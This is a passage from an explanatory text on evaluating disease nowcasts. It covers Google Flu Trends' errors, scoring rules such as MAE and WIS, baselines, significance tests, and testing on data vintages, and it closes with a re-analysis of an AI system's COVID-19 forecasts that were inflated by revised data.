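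The timing of these changes fits the overestimates that began in 2011, but the changes don't explain the differences between places as well. Winstein (2013), in *The 2012–2013 Divergence of Google Flu Trends*, found that Google's estimate for New England was 3.7 times the official figure, a much larger gap than in the country as a whole. A national change to the search page wouldn't cause this by itself, but local news or worry could. Winstein also found a 72% overestimate in France. Most likely, a surge of searches by worried people added to a smaller, longer-lasting bias that was already present, but the evidence can't separate the two effects. Google kept the queries secret, so outsiders couldn't check which ones had changed.

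Google kept the queries secret because publishing them could change how often people searched for them. When Flu Trends launched, a newspaper article printed one of its real queries, and searches for that query immediately increased.

### Google's defence and revisions

Copeland and colleagues defended the system's earlier record, reporting that its largest national error from the 2008 launch until the 2012–13 season was 1.13 percentage points. That error occurred in the first week of 2012, when Flu Trends gave 2.86% and CDC 1.74%. Lazer and colleagues cite the same week as evidence of a serious problem, because the estimate was about 65% too high. An error of 1.13 points is small compared with a severe winter's peak, but large when the true level is under 2%.

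The claim is also hard to reconcile with the original model's estimates from 2009. For the week of 20 September, just before Google replaced it, the model estimated 1.5% against CDC's 4.2%, an error of 2.8 points. Copeland and colleagues presumably used the revised model's estimates for those months, which were produced after the model had been trained on data from the same months. Google had also replaced the old estimates on its website with retrospective ones from the revised model. Winstein pointed out that most of the public chart of Flu Trends' accuracy was training data.

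Copeland and colleagues say they mainly aimed to identify the start and peak of each season, and that the number of cases was usually a secondary concern. But by Olson and colleagues' measure, the 2012–13 estimates put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late.

Google's statements about retraining also conflict. In 2011, Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models every year. In 2013, Copeland and colleagues wrote that it had not done so, because the 2009 version had performed well. In 2014, Stefansen again described the original model as retrained once a year, in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. Copeland and colleagues give the most specific account, listing only one update since the launch, and it fits the record best.

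They also tried several replacements on five weeks of the 2012–13 season, starting on 23 December. The average errors below come from their weekly figures.

| Model | Average error (percentage points) | Estimate for week of 13 January (CDC: 4.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Version in use | 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Same method, retrained on 2003–2012 | 2.4 | 8.2% |
| Lasso | 1.9 | 6.9% |
| Bayesian structural time series | 1.7 | 6.3% |
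| Elastic Net | 1.1 | 5.8% |

Retraining alone would have roughly halved the error. The lasso and the Elastic Net did better. They give each query its own coefficient instead of adding all the queries together, so a surge in one query has less effect on the total. All of the models' estimates were still too high in January. The comparison covers only five weeks, and Google made it after seeing its estimates go wrong that season. The 2012–13 season had therefore become validation data, and the 1.1 is weak evidence of how the model would perform the next winter.

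Google launched an updated model for 2013–14. Lazer and colleagues say it used the Elastic Net and damped searches during heavy news coverage, whereas Stefansen says it was the original method, retrained. Its estimates were above CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks, its peak was about 30% too high, and it wasn't significantly more accurate than a simple projection from older CDC figures. Lazer and colleagues note that the update may just have lowered all the estimates without improving the link between searches and illness. If so, the model could underestimate flu in a season with both heavy coverage and a lot of illness.

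For 2014–15, Google switched to a model that used CDC's latest figures during the season. Lazer welcomed the change in The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014), but still wanted researchers to be able to see at least some of the search terms. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining the site and give the search data to CDC and university researchers, several of whom have since built their own models.

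### Which failures a better test could have caught

The data ended in May 2008 and included no pandemic, so no split could have tested the model on one. CDC's regional figures also didn't cover the summer, so Ginsberg and colleagues had no data to train or test on for the months when most of the 2009 pandemic's first wave occurred. They called their summer estimates unvalidated.

The developers could have made the test harder. They held out only the latest season, which was much like the others. The 2003–04 season peaked in late December, and Cook and colleagues' figures show that it was the original model's least accurate season before the pandemic, even though the model had trained on it. If the developers had held it out, they would probably have found a larger error and had some warning about unusual seasons. They could also have reported the size of the errors along with the correlation.

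It would also have been useful to run the same test on the basketball and Oscar queries, much as Bodnar and Salathé did with zombie tweets. If those queries had also scored above 0.9 in 2007–08, that would have shown that the test couldn't distinguish a model that tracks flu from one that only tracks winter.

The training data for Google's revised model left out May 2008 to March 2009, so the winter of 2008–09 could have served as a held-out season. Cook and colleagues instead report a single correlation of 0.94 for 2003 to March 2009, most of which was training data.

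Probably no split of the earlier data into training and held-out seasons would have caught the 2012–13 failure. The revised Google Flu Trends model had tracked the autumn 2009 wave well, and its national R² was 0.95 and 0.88 in the next two seasons. Few nowcasts have passed three live tests like these. The relationship between searches and illness then changed, or had already begun to change, and data from before such a change can't show how a model will perform after it. Statisticians call this kind of change concept drift.

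Continued monitoring could have caught the failure, probably a year earlier. In summer 2012, Google decided not to retrain the model. Winstein later asked whether there had been any clues at that point, and Lazer and colleagues' count suggests there were. The estimates had been too high almost every week since the previous August, and by about 65% in early January. A weekly record of whether each estimate was too high or too low would have revealed this, although the season's correlation did not.

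A modeller who finds drift then has to decide what to do about it. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2024), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare three options: keeping the model, adjusting its predictions with a small new sample, or refitting it completely. They score each option by

U = −(expected squared error) − (λ/2) × risk − (θ/2) × ambiguity.

Error here means error in the quantity that people use the predictions to estimate. Risk is the variation in that error due to sampling, and ambiguity is the variation due to not knowing how well an adjustment will correct for drift. The user chooses λ and θ according to how much they dislike each. One suggestion is to set them high enough that the method rarely recommends changing the model just after training, when there should be little drift. Hoffman and colleagues used Google Flu Trends as one of their test cases and concluded that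 keeping such a model unchanged is rarely reasonable.

Santillana and colleagues tested how much frequent refitting could have improved Google Flu Trends. They took 100 queries chosen using data up to March 2009, gave each its own coefficient, and refitted the model every week to CDC figures up to two weeks old. For the first pandemic wave, the correlation was 0.89 instead of 0.29, and for the second, the estimated peak was 8.0% against CDC's 7.7%. Some of this improvement may come from the separate coefficients rather than the refitting. In 2012–13, the model still overestimated the peak, at 7.7% against CDC's 6.1%. Its estimates began to improve two weeks later, when the error first became visible in the CDC figures.

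## Measuring the gain over a simple baseline

Many nowcasting papers, including the one that introduced Google Flu Trends, report how closely their estimates correlate with official figures. Correlation is a poor main score because a nowcast that was always double the true figure would be badly wrong every week and still have a perfect correlation.

| Week | Official ILI% | Nowcast | Error | Previous official figure | Error |
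|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The nowcast's correlation with the official figures is 1, but its average error is 3.75 percentage points. In weeks 2 to 4, repeating the previous official figure gives an average error of 2.33 points, compared with 4.33 for the nowcast. The repeated figures have a correlation of −0.33 with the official figures for those weeks, so correlation wrongly ranks the nowcast above this baseline.

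Correlation measures how closely a nowcast would match the true values if it were rescaled afterwards with the best-fitting straight line. Here, halving every estimate would make the nowcast perfect. But nobody using it in January knows the right rescaling, which can change from one winter to the next, as it did for Flu Trends in 2012–13.

### Errors in size and timing

The average error in these examples is the mean absolute error (MAE). If x is the nowcast and y the official figure in each of n weeks,

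MAE = (1/n) × Σ |x − y|.

The root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, then takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (x − y)²].

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in percentage points of influenza-like illness (ILI). Suppose one nowcast is wrong by 1 point in each of four weeks, and another is exactly right in three weeks and wrong by 4 points in the other. Both have an MAE of 1, but the first has an RMSE of 1 and the second has an RMSE of 2. RMSE is the better choice if one large miss does more harm than several small ones.

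With either score, a few weeks around the peak can decide the result for a whole season. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) describes a model entered in FluSight, CDC's annual flu forecasting contest, in 2024–25. In the first five weeks and at the end of the season, the model beat a baseline that repeats the last known figure, but it greatly overestimated the peak. Over the whole season, its MAE for national hospital admissions was 35% higher than the baseline's.

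They also entered the model in a Canadian contest, which takes the median of each model's weekly scores instead of the mean, so a few terrible weeks hardly count. The model came first for flu, although it again did badly around the peak. It competed against only two other models and a baseline, so the use of the median may not be the only reason it came first. The mean seems a better summary for a health department, since hospitals are fullest at the peak.

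Timing needs its own scores. The peak error is the number of weeks between the estimated and official peaks. The onset error is the number of weeks between the estimated and official starts of the epidemic, which are defined by a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the official figures in the table above put the start in week 3, the nowcast puts it in week 2, and the repeated figures put it in week 4. The nowcast identifies the correct peak week, while the repeated figures place the peak a week late.

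A baseline that repeats last week's figure reproduces the whole curve one week late, with the correct height. A nowcast that misses the peak by a week therefore does no better on timing than this baseline. Each season provides only one onset error and one peak error, so it takes many seasons to show a reliable difference in these scores.

### Scoring a range

A nowcast should come with a range, and the range needs testing too. Interval coverage is the share of official figures that fall inside the range. A 95% range should contain about 95% of them.

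Average coverage can hide failures at the worst times. FluSight combines its entrants' forecasts into an ensemble by taking their median. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report that the ensemble's 95% ranges for one week ahead contained 86% of the official figures in 2022–23. In the worst week, in late November, when admissions were climbing steeply, the ranges contained 29%.

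Coverage alone also rewards vagueness, because a range from 0% to 100% always contains the answer. The weighted interval score (WIS) adds a penalty for width. For a range from l to u that should miss a share α of the time, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the official figure to the range).

The distance is zero if the official figure is inside the range. A 95% range has an α of 0.05, so each point of a miss costs 40 points. For a 50% range, it costs 4. The WIS combines K ranges with the median estimate m:

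WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½).

Suppose a nowcast has a median of 4.0%, a 50% range of 3.6–4.4% and a 95% range of 2.8–5.2%, and the official figure turns out to be 4.6%. The 50% range is 0.8 wide and misses the figure by 0.2, so its interval score is 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6. The 95% range contains the figure, so its score is its width, 2.4. The WIS is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.025 × 2.4)/2.5, or 0.30. The table compares this nowcast with two others that have the same median.

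| 50% range | 95% range | WIS if official figure is 4.0% | WIS if official figure is 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.95–4.05 | 3.9–4.1 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 3.6–4.4 | 2.8–5.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2–6 | 0–8 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Narrow ranges score best if the median is exactly right and much worse if it isn't. A nowcast with no range has a weighted interval score (WIS) equal to its absolute error, so the WIS can compare nowcasts that give a single estimate with those that give ranges. FluSight asks for 23 percentiles, which provide a median and 11 ranges.

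A model can have a good WIS even when its prediction ranges are poorly calibrated, so coverage is worth reporting alongside the WIS. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that Influpaint, a model based on a method used in image generators, ranked first of 36 FluSight models on both WIS and MAE in 2024–25, but that its 50% ranges contained only 14.8% of the official figures.

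Influpaint ranked only 11th that season on relative WIS, which compares a model's score with the baseline's. A value below 1 means the model did better. Rankings by average WIS and relative WIS can differ because models skip some forecasts, and average WIS depends on which ones they skip. In 2022–23, an early version of Influpaint had an average WIS of 61.1 against the baseline's 67.7, yet its relative WIS was 1.05. It had submitted 76% of the possible forecasts and probably missed some of the harder ones. A modeller should always score the nowcast and the baseline on the same weeks and places.

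The comparison with the baseline also depends on the scale. Large states and peak weeks dominate a score computed on raw counts. If the modeller takes logarithms first, an estimate that is double the true number scores equally badly at 100 admissions and at 10,000. In Mathis and colleagues' results for 2022–23, one model from Johns Hopkins University had a relative WIS of 1.88 on raw counts, much worse than the baseline, and 0.82 on logarithms, clearly better than it. The modeller should choose the scale before seeing the scores, according to whether users care more about numbers of patients or about proportional changes.

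### Three simple baselines

The simplest baseline repeats the last official figure. It should use the latest figure published by the time of the nowcast, even though that figure may be one or two weeks old. FluSight's version adds a range based on past week-to-week changes. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* that this version counts each change as both a rise and a fall, so the median stays at the last figure.

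This baseline's ranges can be poor, which makes it easier to beat on WIS. In Frutos and colleagues' national results for 2023–24, its 50% ranges contained only 10.5% of the official figures. The FluSight ensemble's WIS was 26% lower than the baseline's, but its MAE was 14% lower. Much of the ensemble's advantage on WIS therefore came from better ranges, and someone who needed only a central estimate would have gained less.

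Another baseline is the seasonal average, the typical figure for that time of year in earlier seasons. Delphi's *season summary 2025* describes a version that uses a seven-week window around the same date in past seasons. That version scored poorly in 2024–25, a winter that was worse and longer than the ones before it. For a nowcast, the seasonal average is mainly useful as a check for "winter detectors", because a model that can't beat it may only be tracking the time of year.

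Beating the seasonal average isn't a great achievement, though, because the average ignores recent official figures, which already show whether a winter is mild or severe. ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* reports on a comparison of ILI forecasts in which over half of the models consistently beat the seasonal average.

An autoregressive model uses those figures. A basic version is

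ILI this week = a + b₁ × (ILI last week) + b₂ × (ILI two weeks ago),

with coefficients estimated from the training seasons. If a = 0, b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = −0.5, the model assumes that the next change will be half as large as the last one. In the four-week example, it gives 5% for week 3 and 7% for week 4. Its errors are 1 and 4 points, compared with 2 and 3 for repeating the last figure, so it gains a point while flu is rising and loses one when flu turns down.

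The quality of an autoregressive baseline depends on how much work goes into it. Shemetov and Weber report that theirs improved a lot when they trained it only on weeks within four weeks either side of the same time of year. A modeller who puts much more work into the nowcast than into its baseline will overstate the gain.

### The same model with and without the new data

Even a win over a good baseline doesn't show that searches or posts helped. Many nowcasts also use recent official figures, and these may be doing all the work. The useful comparison is between two versions of the same model, one of which has an extra term:

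ILI this week = a + b₁ × (ILI last week) + b₂ × (ILI two weeks ago) + c × (searches this week).

The modeller fits both versions to the same training seasons, tunes them equally carefully and scores them on the same unseen weeks. The gain from the searches is then

gain = 1 − (error with searches / error without searches).

In 2014, Lazer and colleagues reported the MAE of three estimates of national ILI on weeks outside the training data. One came from Google Flu Trends alone, one from older CDC figures and the time of year, and one from all of these combined.

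| Estimate | MAE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 |
| Combined | 0.232 |

Flu Trends alone had 56% more error than the model without searches. But adding Flu Trends to that model reduced its error by 25%, so the searches contained useful information that the official figures lacked. These differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing the combined model with Flu Trends alone would have given a 52% reduction, most of which came from adding the CDC figures.

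The combined model also used Flu Trends' own recent errors, so the 25% gain comes from both adding Flu Trends and continually correcting it. Lazer and colleagues point out that older CDC figures already predict national flu so well that there is little room to improve. They think search data could be more valuable for small areas, where the CDC can't easily produce figures.

Adding a data stream can easily change something else by accident. Delphi had two autoregressive models for flu admissions in 2024–25, one with emergency department visits and one without. The records of emergency visits covered a short period, so including them meant dropping two other flu datasets from training, one of which went back to 2000. The difference between the two models' scores combines the benefit of the new data with the harm from losing the old. Delphi's equivalent COVID-19 models didn't have this problem,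 because there were no older datasets to drop.

### How often forecasts beat the baseline

FluSight provides the largest set of comparisons with a simple baseline. Teams submit forecasts each week before the outcome is known, so nobody can fit a model to the answers. The results show how much a comparison with a baseline can change from year to year. We can't infer from them how many nowcasts would beat the baseline, because most of the forecasts are for the coming weeks, which are harder to predict than the current one.

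Mathis and colleagues report that 6 of 23 models beat the last-value baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. These totals include the baseline itself and the FluSight ensemble. The table excludes both and adds 2023–24 results from CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

| Season | Models from teams | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| 2022–23 | 16 | 11 (69%) |
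| 2023–24 | 28 | 19 (68%) |

CDC used logarithms for the 2023–24 scores, so that row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Part of the jump after 2021–22 seems to have come from the baseline doing worse rather than from better models. The baseline repeats the last figure, which works badly when the numbers are changing quickly, and admissions in 2022–23 rose steeply to 26,600 a week in early December and then fell fast. *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons* (Nagraj, Williams and Turner, 2023) compared the same two seasons. Forecasts were generally better relative to the baseline in the second season, but the typical errors of the teams that entered both had mostly changed only modestly.

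The ensemble's lead over the baseline also varied by season. In Frutos and colleagues' state-level results, its WIS was 27% lower than the baseline's in 2022–23, 26% lower in 2023–24 and 40% lower in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed rapidly. A percentage gain from one season therefore depends on that season as well as on the model.

The performance of individual models varied a lot between seasons. In 2021–22, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH was slightly worse than the baseline, with a relative WIS of 1.02. The next season it came first, with 0.61. Frutos and colleagues found similar reversals when they tested six ways of giving more weight to models that had recently done well. The table compares two of these methods with the ordinary ensemble on national forecasts, so a value below 1 means the weighting helped.

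| Weighting method | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, weights from last 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, weights from last 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

After two seasons, the first method looked like a safe improvement and the second looked very poor. In the third season, the second was the best of all six, and the first was worse than no weighting. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the ordinary ensemble may be preferable until one method wins more consistently, and they warn that three seasons is a small sample.

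*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons and found that the FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no single type of model was consistently best. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) notes that accuracy again fell during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season.

### How much a few seasons prove

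Five seasons of 30 weeks give 150 weekly comparisons between a nowcast and its baseline, but these are far from independent because a nowcast's errors tend to persist from week to week. Adding places helps less than it seems to, since their epidemics are similar. Scores also vary widely. Delphi found that the standard deviation of each model's scores in 2024–25 was larger than its average score, and advised against drawing many conclusions from the averages.

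A cautious approach is to treat each season as one observation and use a sign test, which counts the seasons in which the nowcast beats the baseline. If the nowcast were no better than the baseline, each season would be like a coin toss, and the chance of five wins in five seasons would be 1/32. Five losses would be equally likely, so the two-sided p-value for five wins is 2/32, or 0.0625, which still misses the usual 5% level.

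A nowcast that beats its baseline in six out of six seasons has a p-value of 0.031 on a two-sided sign test, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. If it loses one season, it needs eight wins in nine seasons to pass. A nowcast whose true win rate is 80% has only a 26% chance of winning six seasons in a row, so failing the sign test is weak evidence that a nowcast is useless.

The sign test ignores the size of each win. A paired t-test takes size into account, but assumes that the differences between seasons are roughly normally distributed. Suppose a nowcast reduces the MAE by 0.10, 0.02, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.08 points in five seasons. The average gain is 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.14, so this test does find a significant improvement. Now suppose a pandemic occurs in the sixth season and the nowcast's MAE is 0.20 points worse than the baseline's, a risk that five ordinary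 winters could not have revealed. The average gain falls to 0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.16.

Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, which works with the weekly errors. For each week, let d be the baseline's error minus the nowcast's, using absolute or squared errors. The test statistic is

DM = (average d) / √(V/n),

where n is the number of weeks. V is the variance of d plus twice the sum of its covariances with its own values one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

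The covariances can make a big difference. Suppose the average d over 150 weeks is 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Treating the weeks as independent gives a statistic of 2.04, which is just significant. If d has a one-week autocorrelation of 0.8 that decays geometrically at longer lags, V is nine times larger. The 150 weeks then carry about as much information as 17 independent weeks, and the statistic drops to 0.68.

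The modeller has to estimate these covariances from a handful of winters, and an estimate that is too low makes a chance gain look like a real one. The test also assumes that d behaves the same way throughout the record. With flu, the differences tend to be tiny in October and large in January, and they may change permanently when people's search habits change.

The Diebold–Mariano test also tends to miss small but real gains when it is used to compare a model with and without a data stream. A useless stream makes the larger model slightly worse on new data, which makes the usual cut-off of 1.96 inaccurate. For a flu nowcast, it seems best to show the gain in each season separately and use the test only as a supplement.

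### The case for in-sample tests

Some economists argue that holding data out is the wrong way to test whether an input helps. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, compare in-sample and out-of-sample tests. An in-sample test would fit the model with searches to every season and check whether the coefficient c differs from zero by more than chance would explain. An out-of-sample test would check whether searches reduce the error on held-out seasons. With the right cut-offs, both tests have the same false alarm rate, but the in-sample test generally has more power to detect a real effect because it uses all the data.

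The loss of power can be large. If a test on six seasons has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the same test on only two of those seasons has about a 37% chance. This comparison is simplified, but a loss of that size would be hard for most nowcasting studies to absorb because they have few seasons to begin with.

Inoue and Kilian also reject the idea that held-out data automatically protects against choosing a model that did well by chance. Whether the test is in-sample or held-out, its cut-off has to allow for the number of models tried.

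In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold, who helped devise the Diebold–Mariano test, says it was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them. For choosing between models, he generally prefers methods that use the full sample and penalise complexity. He still finds held-out comparisons useful for learning how well models would have predicted in particular past periods.

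This argument is strongest when the modeller has chosen a few inputs in advance, their link to illness is stable, and the test allows for autocorrelation. An example is testing whether one query, "symptoms of flu", adds anything to an autoregressive model. Using every season to estimate c makes sense there, and a disappointing result on one or two held-out winters shouldn't outweigh clear evidence from ten.

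Nowcasts built on search data often don't meet the conditions for a valid in-sample test. Google chose the queries for Flu Trends from 50 million candidates, so an in-sample test would need a stricter significance threshold to account for all of them. The relationship between searches and illness also changes over time, so a coefficient can be clearly different from zero on average over ten years and still be wrong for the next winter.

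An in-sample test of c also doesn't measure how much the nowcast improves. Even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough data. When data are scarce, adding searches can make the nowcast worse even if their effect is real, because estimating one more coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the expected squared error on each new week, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of independent training weeks. If searches reduce the expected squared error by less than that, the nowcast is more accurate without them. An in-sample test can justify continuing to study a data stream, but estimating next winter's error still requires seasons that the model hasn't seen.

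## Testing with only the data available at the time

Revised official figures can leak information into a test even when the modeller holds out a complete season and chooses the queries without it. Health agencies revise their counts for weeks as late reports arrive, so a file downloaded today contains corrections that weren't available during the season. A nowcast that uses recent official figures as inputs will usually look more accurate with the corrected figures than it could have been at the time.

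The remedy is to test on data vintages. A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. For each week of the held-out season, the modeller should give the model only that week's vintage and score its estimate against the agency's final figure.

### One week through its vintages

Hospital admissions in Germany make a good example because the revisions are large and fairly regular. *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) examines weekly admissions for severe acute respiratory infection, which Germany's public health institute estimates from about 70 hospitals. New figures come out on Thursdays and cover the week that ended the previous Sunday. On average, the first release contains about 75% of the eventual total, and corrections after three weeks are negligible.

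The numbers below are invented but follow the same pattern. Each row is one vintage.

| Release date | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2,250 | – | – |
| 18 January | 2,760 | 2,625 | – |
| 25 January | 2,940 | 3,220 | 3,000 |
| 1 February | 3,000 | 3,430 | 3,680 |
| 8 February | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,920 |
| 15 February | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| 22 February | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |

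Suppose someone makes a nowcast for week 3 on 25 January. The inputs are the figures in that row: 2,940, 3,220 and 3,000. Admissions seem to have fallen in week 3, but they really rose from 3,500 to 4,000. That final figure is the target, and it didn't appear until 15 February. A model that assumes first releases are 75% complete would estimate 3,000/0.75 = 4,000. If this release had been only 70% complete, the first figure would have been 2,800 and the estimate 3,733.

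Now suppose the modeller runs the test in May instead. To try to recreate the data available on 25 January, they download the latest file and delete everything after week 3. But the inputs are now 3,000, 3,500 and 4,000. The last is the target itself, so a nowcast that copies it will have no error.

The leak is harder to spot in a forecast. Suppose the settled figure for week 4 is 4,500, and the model forecasts it by adding the latest weekly change to the latest count. With the May file, the forecast is 4,000 + 500 = 4,500, which is exactly right. With the vintage of 25 January, it is 3,000 − 220 = 2,780, which is 1,720 too low.

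Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, use a notation that keeps the two versions apart. Slightly simplified, y(t, T) is the value for week t as reported at time T. A nowcast made at time T has

inputs: y(1, T), y(2, T), …, y(T, T)

target: y(T, F),

where F is a date by which the figures have stabilised. In the example, the figure for week 3 is 3,000 as an input and 4,000 as a target.

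Training also needs to keep initial and settled figures separate. Guan and colleagues train their model with the figures reported at the time as inputs and the settled ones as targets. If a modeller uses settled figures for both, the model will give the newest figure too much weight, because that figure was always right in its training data. Modellers also have to leave the newest weeks out of training until their targets have settled.

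The modeller has to decide when a figure counts as final. Wolffram and colleagues use the value published four weeks after the first release, which gives every week the same time for revisions. The resulting series doesn't match any single file the institute released. Scoring everything against the latest file is simpler, but gives older weeks more time for revisions. The target is harder to define for coronavirus variants, because the system for classifying them changes over time. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* covers eight months of real-time estimates made under these conditions, from October 2024 to June 2025.

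### How much revisions matter

A retrospective test on revised data can give a realistic picture of accuracy even when the revisions are large. Wolffram and colleagues found that their forecasts were only slightly less accurate than hypothetical ones made from data with no reporting delay. Their system first corrects the recent figures for late reports, which recovers most of what is missing. Testing on revised data is more misleading for a model with no such correction, or when reporting delays are erratic.

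Revisions can also lower a count. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, ran models every week from May to October 2025 and later compared the results with the full season's data. New Zealand's count of COVID-19 admissions rose when late records arrived and fell when officials decided that an admission hadn't been for COVID-19. The modellers didn't know in advance how often these changes would happen or how big they would be. Their real-time estimates for COVID-19 admissions were mostly too high. The figures for flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common winter lung infection, changed much less.

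For COVID-19 cases, Plank and colleagues also refitted their trend model to the final data, cut off at the last day available in real time. Comparing this fit with the original estimate isolates the effect of revisions, since both end on the same day. Anyone with saved vintages can test a nowcast the same way, by running it on each vintage and on the final figures up to the same day, then reporting both errors.

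Sometimes the official figures don't arrive at all. PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025), published on 31 October, notes that CDC's data on hospitalisations, emergency visits and positive tests had last been updated on 26 September. If a retrospective test on that autumn assumed the usual delay of a week or two, it would give the model several weeks of figures that nobody had at the time.

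Revised data can also make forecasts look better than they are in finance. Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2012), in *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror*, studied whether economic data can predict returns on US government bonds. Revisions accounted for a sizeable share of the apparent predictive power, both in sample and out of sample. Holding out later periods didn't prevent this, because the inputs for those periods had also been revised.

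### Keeping old versions

A nowcast can be tested on the data available at the time only if someone saved that data. Delphi's archive stores each value with the period it describes and the date it was issued. When CDC revises a figure, Delphi adds the new value and keeps the old one. To recreate what was available on 25 January, a modeller requests the data as of that date and receives, for each week, the most recent value issued by then.

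These archives often cover fewer seasons than the final data. The German admissions series goes back to 2014, but public snapshots begin on 28 September 2023. Wolffram and colleagues reconstructed national totals back to early 2023 from PDF reports, but not the figures by age group. For older seasons, a modeller could imitate preliminary figures by applying typical reporting delays to the final ones. That is better than using the final figures directly, but it will miss any unusual delays.

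Search data needs vintages too, even though searches aren't reported late. Google Trends, the public source of search figures, scales them so that the busiest week in the requested period is 100. Suppose weekly flu searches per 100,000 are 20 in December, 30 in January and 60 in February. The January figure is 100 if the requested period ends in January, but 50 if it ends in February.

| Downloaded in | December | January | February |
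|---|---|---|---|
| December | 100 | – | – |
| January | 67 | 100 | – |
| February | 33 | 50 | 100 |

In the February download, December's value of 33 shows that searches later tripled, which nobody using the data in December could have known. A modeller who downloads the whole season afterwards therefore leaks the height of the peak into the data for every earlier week. Google also calculates these figures from a sample of searches, so the same request can give slightly different numbers on different days.

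People delete posts and platforms remove accounts, so anyone who downloads last winter's posts today will miss some that a live system would have counted. It is worth saving each download with its date from the start of a project, because it may be impossible to recreate later.

### The AI-written COVID-19 forecasts

A recent dispute shows how much this can matter. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a program, and ERA runs it and scores the result. ERA then picks a promising program for the model to rewrite, and repeats this process hundreds or thousands of times.

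One of ERA's tasks was to predict weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, for the current week and the three after it. CDC's COVID-19 Forecast Hub sets the same task for dozens of expert teams and combines their forecasts into an ensemble, which Aygün and colleagues call the gold standard. For the 2024–25 season, ERA's average WIS, an error score for forecast ranges, was 25.9, which is 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1.

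ERA's evaluation split the data properly by time. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a program using the six weeks before it and trained only on earlier data. But all the figures came from the data available on 1 May 2025, near the end of the season. The paper's methods section acknowledges that this ignores any differences from the data available on the date of each forecast. The teams in the CDC ensemble made their forecasts during the season with preliminary figures, so they didn't have the same information as ERA.

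ERA's search may have made the leak worse. Each reported run tried 2,000 candidate programs. If the newest figure has always been corrected already, the best scores will tend to go to programs that rely on it heavily and predict narrow ranges, although in live use it is usually the least reliable figure.

A disease forecaster at the University of Virginia discussed the preprint in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), the month it came out. He was impressed that ERA had beaten the ensemble, but pointed out that models with strong historical results had often failed in real time, partly because agencies fill in and correct their counts afterwards. He wanted to see a live test before calling the result a breakthrough.

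*Nature*'s referees didn't raise the issue of revisions, according to the published *Peer Review File*. The referee who looked most closely at the COVID-19 work asked for plots of the predictions to check that ERA hadn't just been lucky. In quiet periods, a low, flat forecast with a narrow range can score very well. After seeing the plots, the referee thought the clearest advantage of the AI-written models was that their ranges were narrower but still usually contained the true figure. Corrected inputs could produce the same advantage, because forecasts that start from settled figures are less uncertain.

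In August 2026, Bracher and Funk published a re-analysis that traced virtually all of ERA's gain to data revisions. They grouped the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed. ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble was 1.00 (no gain) where the figure changed by at most 1%, and 0.69 (a 31% gain) where it changed by more than 25%.

This is strong evidence, because a better forecasting method should also have shown some advantage where the figures barely changed, and ERA showed none. In principle, ERA could still have been better at forecasting just for the states and weeks that happened to have large revisions.

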